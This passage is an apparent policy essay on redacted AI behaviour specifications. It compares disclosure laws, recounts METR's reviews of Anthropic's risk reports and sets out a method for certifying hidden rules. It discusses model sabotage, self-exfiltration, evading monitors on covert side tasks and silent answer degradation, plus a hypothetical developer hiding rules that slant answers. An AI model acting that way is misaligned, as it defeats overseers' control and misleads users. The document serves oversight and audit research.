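| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | In public summaries, protecting safeguards and commercial information |
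| Notice of a redaction | Its character and justification | Its character and justification | None |
| Official who receives the full text | None | None yet, but the new office could require frameworks | AI Office, subject to national security laws |
| Retention | Five years | Five years | Ten years for listed documents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

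### One hidden rule under the three laws

Suppose rule 17 in Larch's specification reads, "Refuse requests to grow the bacteria listed below in quantity, unless the customer has bought our Research Plus plan." Larch blacks out the whole rule and cites public safety. The list may well be dangerous to publish, but Larch could safely disclose the exception for paying customers, which many people would want to know about.

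In California, Larch would not have to disclose anything about the rule if it appeared only in the specification. If Larch quoted it in its risk framework, it could redact the quotation and add a note such as "one sentence on biological safeguards, withheld for public safety". Readers and the Attorney General would see the same note, and would learn from it that a rule existed and roughly what it was about. Strictly, Larch should publish the exception, because hiding it is not necessary for public safety, but nobody outside the company could tell that the note covered two different things. Larch might also claim that the plan's terms were a trade secret.

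New York's readers would learn the same from January 2027. Its regulator would learn more only if the new office required unredacted frameworks.

The AI Office in Brussels would learn at least that Larch's model should refuse requests about growing dangerous bacteria. If rule 17 was in the system prompt, the Office would receive its exact wording. If Larch used the rule only in training, it could list the topic without mentioning the exception. But the code also requires a company to describe its safety measures and their limitations. Letting some customers past a safeguard is a limitation, so an honest report would disclose it. The European public might read only that the model refuses dangerous biology requests, with no sign that Larch had removed a qualification.

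The laws differ more sharply on Larch's hidden rule slanting its model's answers about data-centre taxes. Neither state law covers the rule, because biased answers about taxes are not a catastrophic risk under their definitions. A regulator is more likely to learn of it under the EU code, because the principles and system prompt in a Model Report are not limited to dangerous subjects. The AI Office might then object, but Larch would not have to tell voters.

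### The federal government's secret framework

The US government has no comparable law. Instead, it has made voluntary arrangements with AI companies, and the terms of the main one are secret.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for giving the government pre-release access to certain advanced models. Mondaq attributes this change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Officials finished the framework around the end of July. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

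Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, but they disclosed little of the framework, as the AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records (60 pages) and would withhold them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

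Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government supplied. According to the index, the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails, identify for AI companies the "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release. The government says it derived those names from confidential customer lists. The remaining record is a draft executive order that discusses legal authority.

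The customer lists are plausibly a commercial secret, but the claim that no passage of the framework can be released is harder to accept. The government relies partly on Exemption 5, which protects internal advice and some communications with the President. That exemption fits a draft order better than a finished document that officials have explained to companies. The government also claims that disclosure would gravely damage national security, which nobody outside can assess. A judge could read seven pages in private in a few minutes, but Bot Mutiny's document review found no ruling on the government's claims.

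Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to sign contracts before they know what the auditors will check. An auditor could certify a company's behaviour rules only if the contract gave the auditor access to them.

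Congress is considering stronger measures, though none had become law by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would have much closer access to the withheld rules than any current American regulator has.

### Whether regulators should read the full text

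Companies have reasons to withhold rules from regulators as well as from the public. A regulator that collects the unpublished rules of every leading developer attracts hackers and foreign spies. Because of this risk, California's legislators limited access to the reports on internal use to state employees with a specific need to know. A developer may also fear that an official who has read its rules will later take a job with a competitor.

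Regulators may not be neutral either. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. Allen raises this as a reason to publish the federal framework, but it also gives companies a reason to be careful, because their hidden rules might reveal which government orders their models would resist, and a hostile administration could use that knowledge against them.

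Critics can reply that companies have disclosed too little when disclosure was voluntary. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting by developers was too inconsistent to protect the public. The EU code shows that companies can accept a confidential reader without publishing everything. If the danger is a partisan government, the objection is to who reads the material, and an independent reviewer would be safer than a ministry.

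The trade-secret ground most needs an outside check because it is the easiest to overuse. Each year, New York's new office could choose a few redactions at random, read the originals at the developer's premises and publish how many were justified by their stated reason. This would take few staff, and the office would not need to store every framework in a central archive that could be stolen.

None of the three laws requires an independent outsider to read the redacted passages and report on them to the public. Outsiders have done this by agreement with a company, as the evaluation group METR did with Anthropic's risk reports.

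## METR's reviews of Anthropic's redacted reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has been reading Anthropic's unredacted risk reports since 2025 and publishing its opinion of the redactions. The reports set out Anthropic's evidence on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, rather than the rules that Claude should follow. But METR's reviews are an example of an outsider judging an AI company's redactions without a law requiring it. Over the following year, Anthropic gave METR much more access to confidential information, but also kept secret much more of what METR learned.

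### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company argued that the risk of *sabotage* from these models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, that contribute to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the redacted version it planned to publish and a draft review by its own stress-testing team. METR interviewed key employees and asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. That was a sensible question because an employee may know about a problem that appears in neither version of the report.

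The redactions were fairly small, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. Anthropic marked each redaction, and METR publicly confirmed this to give readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. Anyone with both versions can check that the public text matches the private one apart from the marked gaps, but this doesn't show that the private text contains everything relevant.

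Two of the withheld subjects affected METR's conclusions: how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR wrote that it relied on redacted information when it agreed that the findings also applied to Opus 4.1. It thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended that the company summarise them.

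Anthropic then explained in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, a measure of how much computation a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. The report still withheld the estimate, but readers could see what kind of evidence was missing and which conclusion depended on it. Larch could do the same for a hidden list of dangerous chemicals by stating how many are on the list and how it chose them.

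METR also disclosed how its criticisms had changed. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier issues, and some of those in the published version were new. Without the earlier figures, readers would have seen only METR's assessment of the report after METR had helped to improve it.

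### Four criteria and five redactions

Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions, with four criteria. METR used these criteria again in early 2026, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Both reviews are titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. The first (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and the second covers the version Anthropic shared on 3 March.

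| Criterion | What METR asked | October 2025 finding | March 2026 finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Small technical passages, each marked | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Does METR agree with the stated reasons? | Yes | Yes, but METR would expand one label |
| Balance | Do the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's interests against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes | Broadly yes, but Anthropic could publish part of one passage |
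| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | Details in two areas were material to its assessment | No large influence on its conclusions |

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions in the March version to "intellectual property protection". METR accepted the labels but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. A reviewer of behaviour rules should be stricter about distinguishing intellectual property from commercially sensitive material, because the commercial label is easy to overuse.

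METR would change the label on the fifth passage, which Anthropic had withheld for "public safety reasons", to "public safety and operational security reasons". Operational security usually means keeping an organisation's own defences secret. A reader who sees only "public safety" will probably assume the passage contains instructions for something dangerous, when part of it may describe how Anthropic protects itself. Both can be good reasons for withholding text, but readers need to know which ones apply.

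METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside, but did not identify the passage when making this point. METR could only suggest publication, whereas the Freedom of Information Act would require an American agency to release such information if the agency could separate it from the rest.

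As worded, the materiality test covers only redactions that are material to one of METR's disagreements with the report. But redacted text can matter just as much when it persuades the reviewer to agree, as it did with Opus 4.1. METR reported that case even though the test didn't cover it. A certificate for behaviour rules should state whether the hidden text affected any of the reviewer's conclusions, favourable or not.

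### Information missing without a redaction

Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions while METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report. METR did not assess whether each answer should have been in the public report, but it indicated where the answers had influenced its opinions. Two examples show how much a review can miss if it covers only marked redactions.

Anthropic had scanned its training environments to see whether they rewarded a model for seeking power. METR first rated the lack of information about this scan as a significant issue, then downgraded it to minor after Anthropic explained more. METR learned, among other things, that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic had checked these by hand and found that they did not look worse than the others.

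The other example concerned a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

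Neither fact was among the report's marked redactions. The public learned them because METR asked questions and published the answers in its review. If Larch's reviewer checked only the thirty marked redactions, they would have no reason to ask how Larch had tested the rules or what had gone wrong.

A report can also be badly argued even when it contains few secrets. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models automating research and development (R&D). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions this time, although METR again used some non-public evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

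METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommended the original to readers because that version described the report as METR had first received it.

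### One statement for four companies

METR was by then also working with Anthropic's competitors. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

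This allowed each company to approve the flattering evidence and hold back the rest. To guard against that, METR stated at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that none of the four companies had redacted anything else that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

The sentence commits METR to a claim that could turn out to be false. If a leak later showed that a company had hidden evidence METR relied on, METR would have to explain itself. The sentence doesn't show how much the companies withheld, and it depends on METR's view of what was important.

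METR was asking about one kind of catastrophe, so it probably agreed with most of its readers about what was important. A behaviour specification is harder to review because its readers have different concerns. Larch's rule about reporting union organisers would be irrelevant to a reviewer looking for catastrophic risks, but a union would consider it the most important line in the document. A reviewer who copied METR's statement would therefore need to list the conclusions their version covers.

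### A review that Anthropic could veto

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

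Three METR staff members reviewed the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that their review was fairly light. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after hearing from the company, but did not change its conclusions.

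Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the omissions were material.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear, but a veto makes a reviewer's whole record harder to interpret. If a company blocks one review in five, the public sees four and may not know about the fifth. METR disclosed the veto, so readers can take it into account. A reviewer of behaviour rules should refuse this term or insist on the right to announce any veto.

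Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model can read a long report in minutes and could be good at finding places where the public and private versions differ. But reassurance from Claude would be weak evidence, because Anthropic trains Claude and decides what it can see, and the report concerns whether models like Claude might be hiding something. An objection would be more useful, because people could check it for themselves.

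### Eleven weeks inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under the older terms and did not have this access.

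The new arrangement produced a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

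Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In the first two reviews, METR had instead assessed redactions that Anthropic made to its own reports.

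METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what it had agreed to protect.

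These rights put METR in a much better position than Senator Wyden, who could tell the public only that a secret would stun them. Readers of METR's study know which subjects are missing and that those subjects matter. But they cannot check METR's reasoning, and the published data show how much difference that makes.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate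 was 1.4.

Someone with only the public data could therefore argue that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. METR settled on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Its judgement may well be right, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different figure from the same files. A second independent review of such evidence would be more valuable than a longer statement from the first reviewer.

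The missing analysis of bottlenecks causes a similar problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Readers get an alarming conclusion without the reasons for it, much as they would have with the Senate's study of CIA detention if its chair had accepted the first round of redactions.

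A headline finding also tends to lose its qualifications as it spreads. AP (2026) summarised the study as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omitted that the finding concerned well-specified tasks, and how uncertain METR was. The same could easily happen to a certificate, so its first sentence should include its most important limits.

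### Different wording in public and in private

On the same day, METR published a companion review of what Anthropic said about automated research in its August Risk Report. The team had read both versions of the report, which differed on an important point.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in private. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

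The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic's best guess was below two and the company suspected that even this was too high. But the public wording ruled out a possibility that Anthropic called plausible in the private version. A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was confident it had not reached a factor of two, and would have changed their mind after reading the private one. By that test, the difference was material to judging how fast research was moving.

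In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further after reading the November assessment, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When a company is this close to a threshold, small changes in wording can determine whether outsiders think the company has crossed it.

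A reviewer of behaviour rules should therefore check the marked gaps and also compare the wording of the public and private texts. Suppose Larch tells the public that its model "does not favour Larch's products", while the internal version reads "does not usually favour Larch's products, though it may in shopping advice". The public version leaves out the exception that a customer would want to know about, and no blacked-out text marks the omission.

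### The case for and against the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

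This argument is stronger than it may look. METR was studying what makes AI research faster, so its most informative evidence was probably also the most useful to a competitor. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Publishing details of how to speed up research would have worked against that aim, even if Anthropic had had no profits to protect.

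The same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For each redaction, METR could have stated whether the passage would help a rival build more capable models or only reveal something about Anthropic's business. That would have disclosed little and helped readers judge the explanation.

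Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other companies could then learn which safety methods work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Openness would also let people judge the evaluators' work. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well, and a company can get away with hiring a friendly reviewer.

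Cotra accepted that some redactions to protect intellectual property are unavoidable. The disagreement with Anthropic is mostly about evidence that is useful for both safety and speed. Most behaviour rules are not useful in both ways. A competitor who learned how Claude handles questions about elections, for example, would gain some insight into the product but could not use it to train a more powerful model. Anthropic's best reason for redacting METR's study is therefore a weak reason to hide ordinary behaviour rules.

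Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He wished for fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get a report at all. He also supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A voluntary arrangement does leave a reviewer to choose between a redacted report and none. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic could have refused it access, and the public would not have learned even the headline figure.

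### How far the reviewer depends on the company

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR depends on Anthropic for access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Inspectors general have less reason to worry about this because a statute gives them the right to see an agency's records, whereas METR can do this kind of work only if a company invites it in.

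Anthropic used its control at least once during the study. The plan included a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as the difficulty of classifying the work. But the check would have shown outsiders how much computing power the company devotes to safety, and METR could not insist on finding out. Readers know about this only because METR disclosed it. A certificate should likewise list any question that the reviewer planned to ask but had to abandon.

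One member of METR's team also had a personal conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Few people understand these systems well enough to review them, and the companies under review want to hire those same people. A contract could require reviewers to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed, though this might discourage some good candidates.

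So far, there is little sign that METR has softened its criticism to protect its access. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and received far more access in August. In October it published another critical review while its staff were still working inside the company. However, one developer tolerating criticism for a few months is limited evidence. Anthropic also has alternatives to METR, as it is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and talking to several other organisations. More evaluators could mean more independent opinions, or could let a company replace whichever one it found most troublesome.

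### Parliament asks for the unredacted report

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete November study, which METR had seen. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the committee gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction.

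Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious and thought it right for the committee to examine the subject.

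The letter gave one reason for all the redactions rather than addressing each one, and did not explain why the committee could not read the report in private. Byrne replied the same day, in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and asked for private access. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He set a new deadline of 11 December. Anthropic had not publicly replied by 5 December.

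Byrne also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, because helping every laboratory go faster could itself make the public less safe. But this is a much weaker argument against a private reading, because Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the evidence, so it evidently trusted some outsiders with it.

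Commons committees have a general power to send for people, papers and records, but Byrne's letters are requests rather than formal orders. If Anthropic disobeyed an order, the committee could report it to the House, which could declare the company in contempt. The threat is weak in practice because the House has not fined anyone since 1666 and its powers do not extend abroad. The committee could summon White in London but would struggle to obtain papers that an American company keeps in California.

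Anthropic could also cite a precedent for worrying about leaks. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained confidential Facebook documents from an American businessman visiting London, and published many of them even though a California court had sealed them. The committee believed the public interest justified this, but a company deciding whether to share its secrets would notice that politicians made the final decision.

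Anthropic could address both concerns by letting a few committee members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room, with METR's staff present to answer questions. The two sides would agree beforehand on what the members could publish, including their view on whether the redactions were justified. Without an adviser, the members might be no better placed than the American legislators who were briefed on surveillance programmes they could not evaluate.

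## Certifying a redacted behaviour specification, step by step

Anthropic and the Commons committee began arguing over who could read METR's study after METR had already finished it. A developer and a reviewer of behaviour rules can settle most questions about access before the review starts. Suppose a developer called Larch writes version 5 of its specification, with 600 numbered passages. It publishes 560, blacks out the other 40 and hires a reviewer.

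### Step 1: Fix the text

Larch could show the reviewer one set of hidden passages and later claim to have shown another. To prevent this, it can publish a *commitment*, a string of characters that fixes the text without revealing it. Larch computes the string with a *hash function*, such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns any text into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a string.

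A plain hash can give away a short secret. Suppose readers can see the sentence "Refuse requests to grow [redacted] in quantity". An outsider with a list of 2,000 dangerous microbes could try each name in the gap, hash the results in well under a second and see which one matched. Larch therefore adds a *salt*, a long random string, to each passage before hashing it:

fingerprint = H(passage number, salt, passage text)

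As long as the salt stays secret, the outsider can't test guesses. Each passage needs its own salt, or disclosing one passage would expose the others to guessing.

Larch then builds a *hash tree*. It joins the 600 fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 300. After ten rounds of this, one fingerprint remains, the *root*, which depends on every passage. Larch publishes the root before the review begins, somewhere it can't later alter the record. The reviewer recomputes the root from the copy they receive and checks that it matches the published one.

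If Larch also publishes the 560 salts for the public passages and the 40 fingerprints of the hidden ones, anyone can recompute the root and confirm that the reviewer's copy differs from the public one only in the 40 gaps. By contrast, readers had to trust METR when it confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its redactions.

If Larch later releases passage 407, it publishes the text and the salt. A reader hashes them and compares the result with the published fingerprint. A reader who has kept only the root also needs up to ten neighbouring fingerprints from the tree to recompute it. If Larch has changed a single word, the check fails. The other 39 passages stay secret.

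Larch could still have another rulebook, because the root covers only the passages that Larch put into the tree. Some rules may also take effect outside both the specification and the model's training. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, it disclosed in an accompanying technical document that it would silently degrade the model's answers if a classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that this plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, under which Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help. After a public outcry, Anthropic began visibly sending such requests to another model, Opus 4.8.

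Anthropic had at least announced the practice. A company could apply a similar rule to the members of one political party without telling anyone, and a certificate covering only the specification would still be accurate. Forethought suggests that companies write "system specs" that cover the whole deployed system as well as the model.

Reviewers can reduce the risk of a second rulebook but can't remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends random checks of company logs, as well as protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. It also warns against auditing only a company's most visible product, since the company may run special versions for particular customers. Larch's reviewer should ask for the rules governing every version and any filters and classifiers around the model.

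### Step 2: Write the redaction index

Larch next lists the 40 gaps in a public index, much as an agency does for an American court in a *Vaughn* index. Two of its entries might look like this:

| | Entry 12 | Entry 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Passage 212, "Dangerous biology" | Passage 407, "Company and products" |
| Length | 46 words | 17 words |
| Subject | Organisms that the model must not help anyone grow in quantity | Which questions about AI laws the model treats as questions about Larch's products |
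| Effect | Adds refusals, with no exceptions for customers | Changes which public rule applies |
| People affected | Biologists and students | Anyone who asks about AI regulation |
| Reason for withholding | Public safety, because the list would point to the most dangerous organisms | Trade secret |

Larch first described the subject of entry 31 only as "classification of product questions", and the reviewer asked for a fuller description after reading the passage. Larch should still draft the index, but the reviewer should approve each description.

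Without the length, Larch could put five rules into each passage and hide 200 rules behind 40 redactions.

Even a good index can mislead, because a reader can't tell how much a general description leaves out.

### Step 3: Read everything

Larch might offer to let the reviewer read ten of the 40 hidden passages, chosen at random. Suppose two of the 40 are bad. The chance that the sample misses one of them is 30/40. If it does, the chance that it also misses the other is 29/39, so the chance of missing both is

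30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 0.56

The reviewer would find nothing wrong 56% of the time. Reading 20 passages would reduce this to 24%, and the reviewer would have to read 31 to bring it below 5%. At about 50 words each, the 40 passages total only 2,000 words, so the reviewer should read them all. Sampling made more sense in the hostage-rescue case, where the special master faced thousands of pages.

The reviewer should also read the 560 public passages and the revision history, which shows what Larch moved out of the public text and when.

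Sampling is still useful for training data. Suppose Larch's staff and models have produced 200,000 practice conversations from the specification. If the reviewer checks 300 at random and all of them fit the certified text, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the conversations depart from it. But 1% is 2,000 conversations, which might be enough to teach the model a narrow habit.

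A reviewer can read every word of passage 212 and still not know whether Larch has slipped in a harmless organism that a competitor sells. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor bring in specialists as subcontractors but take responsibility for the whole audit.

### Step 4: Test consistency

Three passages in Larch's specification deal with politics or with the company's products:

- Passage 88 (public): "Discuss political questions objectively and give each major position a fair hearing."
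- Passage 391 (public): "On questions about Larch's products, you may emphasise their benefits."
- Passage 407 (hidden): "Treat questions about laws that would restrict Larch as questions about its products, not as political questions."

Passage 407 changes which questions count as political. If a user asks whether the government should require licences for companies like Larch, passage 407 puts the question under passage 391 instead of passage 88, so the model gives the user Larch's side of the argument. Larch can still claim that its model is objective about politics. A hurried reviewer could miss this because passage 407 doesn't mention objectivity and looks like a harmless rule for sorting questions.

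To see whether the hidden passage is material, the reviewer can add it to the public promise: "Discuss political questions objectively, except for laws that would restrict Larch." Most readers would trust the promise less with that exception. If the reviewer does the same with passage 212, the promise becomes something like "Discuss biology freely, but do not help anyone grow certain dangerous organisms in quantity." Most readers would already have assumed that exception, so the redaction is probably not material.

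Finding such conflicts is harder than judging them. The specification contains 23,180 pairs of passages with at least one hidden, and an AI model could screen them all for a person to check. But Larch's conflict depends on three passages, and about 6.7 million groups of three include a hidden one. A sensible shortcut is to start with hidden passages that define a term or change which rule applies.

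This step works only if the public promises are specific enough to break. If Larch had promised only to "aim for balance where appropriate", passage 407 would arguably be consistent with that promise. The certificate should therefore list any public promises that are too vague to test.

### Step 5: Test the model

The reviewer now knows the hidden rules and needs evidence that the model follows them. As Chan explains in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the AI policy research group GovAI, that evidence can come from watching how the model behaves or from examining how the developer works.

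If the model breaks a rule with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the reviewer sends 3,000 requests covered by passage 212 and the model refuses every one. Setting (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.1%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is no higher than that. When there are no violations, 3/*n* approximates this upper limit.

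A rate of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 violations in a million requests. The figure also depends on how the reviewer ran the test:

- If the reviewer wrote 30 questions and had a program reword each one 100 times, the 3,000 trials would not be independent. In the worst case they would be worth only 30, and the limit would rise to about 10%.
- If the reviewer divided the 3,000 trials equally among all 40 hidden rules, each rule would get 75, and the limit for each would be about 4%.
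- If whoever marks the answers overlooks half of the violations, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

The result applies only to requests like those in the test. Testing an AI with three thousand polite questions in English provides little evidence of how it will respond to questions in Portuguese, or to an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

Writing and marking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using models for both jobs. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model turned each statement in the rules into scenarios and then prompts, which it improved over several rounds using a judge model's scores. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand. Judge models then marked the answers as compliant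 or not.

Their main measure is whether a company's model satisfies the company's own rules when the same model marks the answers, which is a low bar. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The models are now old (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were among the newest), and it is unclear whether the rules Google wrote in 2022 for a system called Sparrow still apply to its models. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often the models broke rules in ordinary use. Even a perfect score on 20 prompts would be compatible with a violation rate of about 14%.

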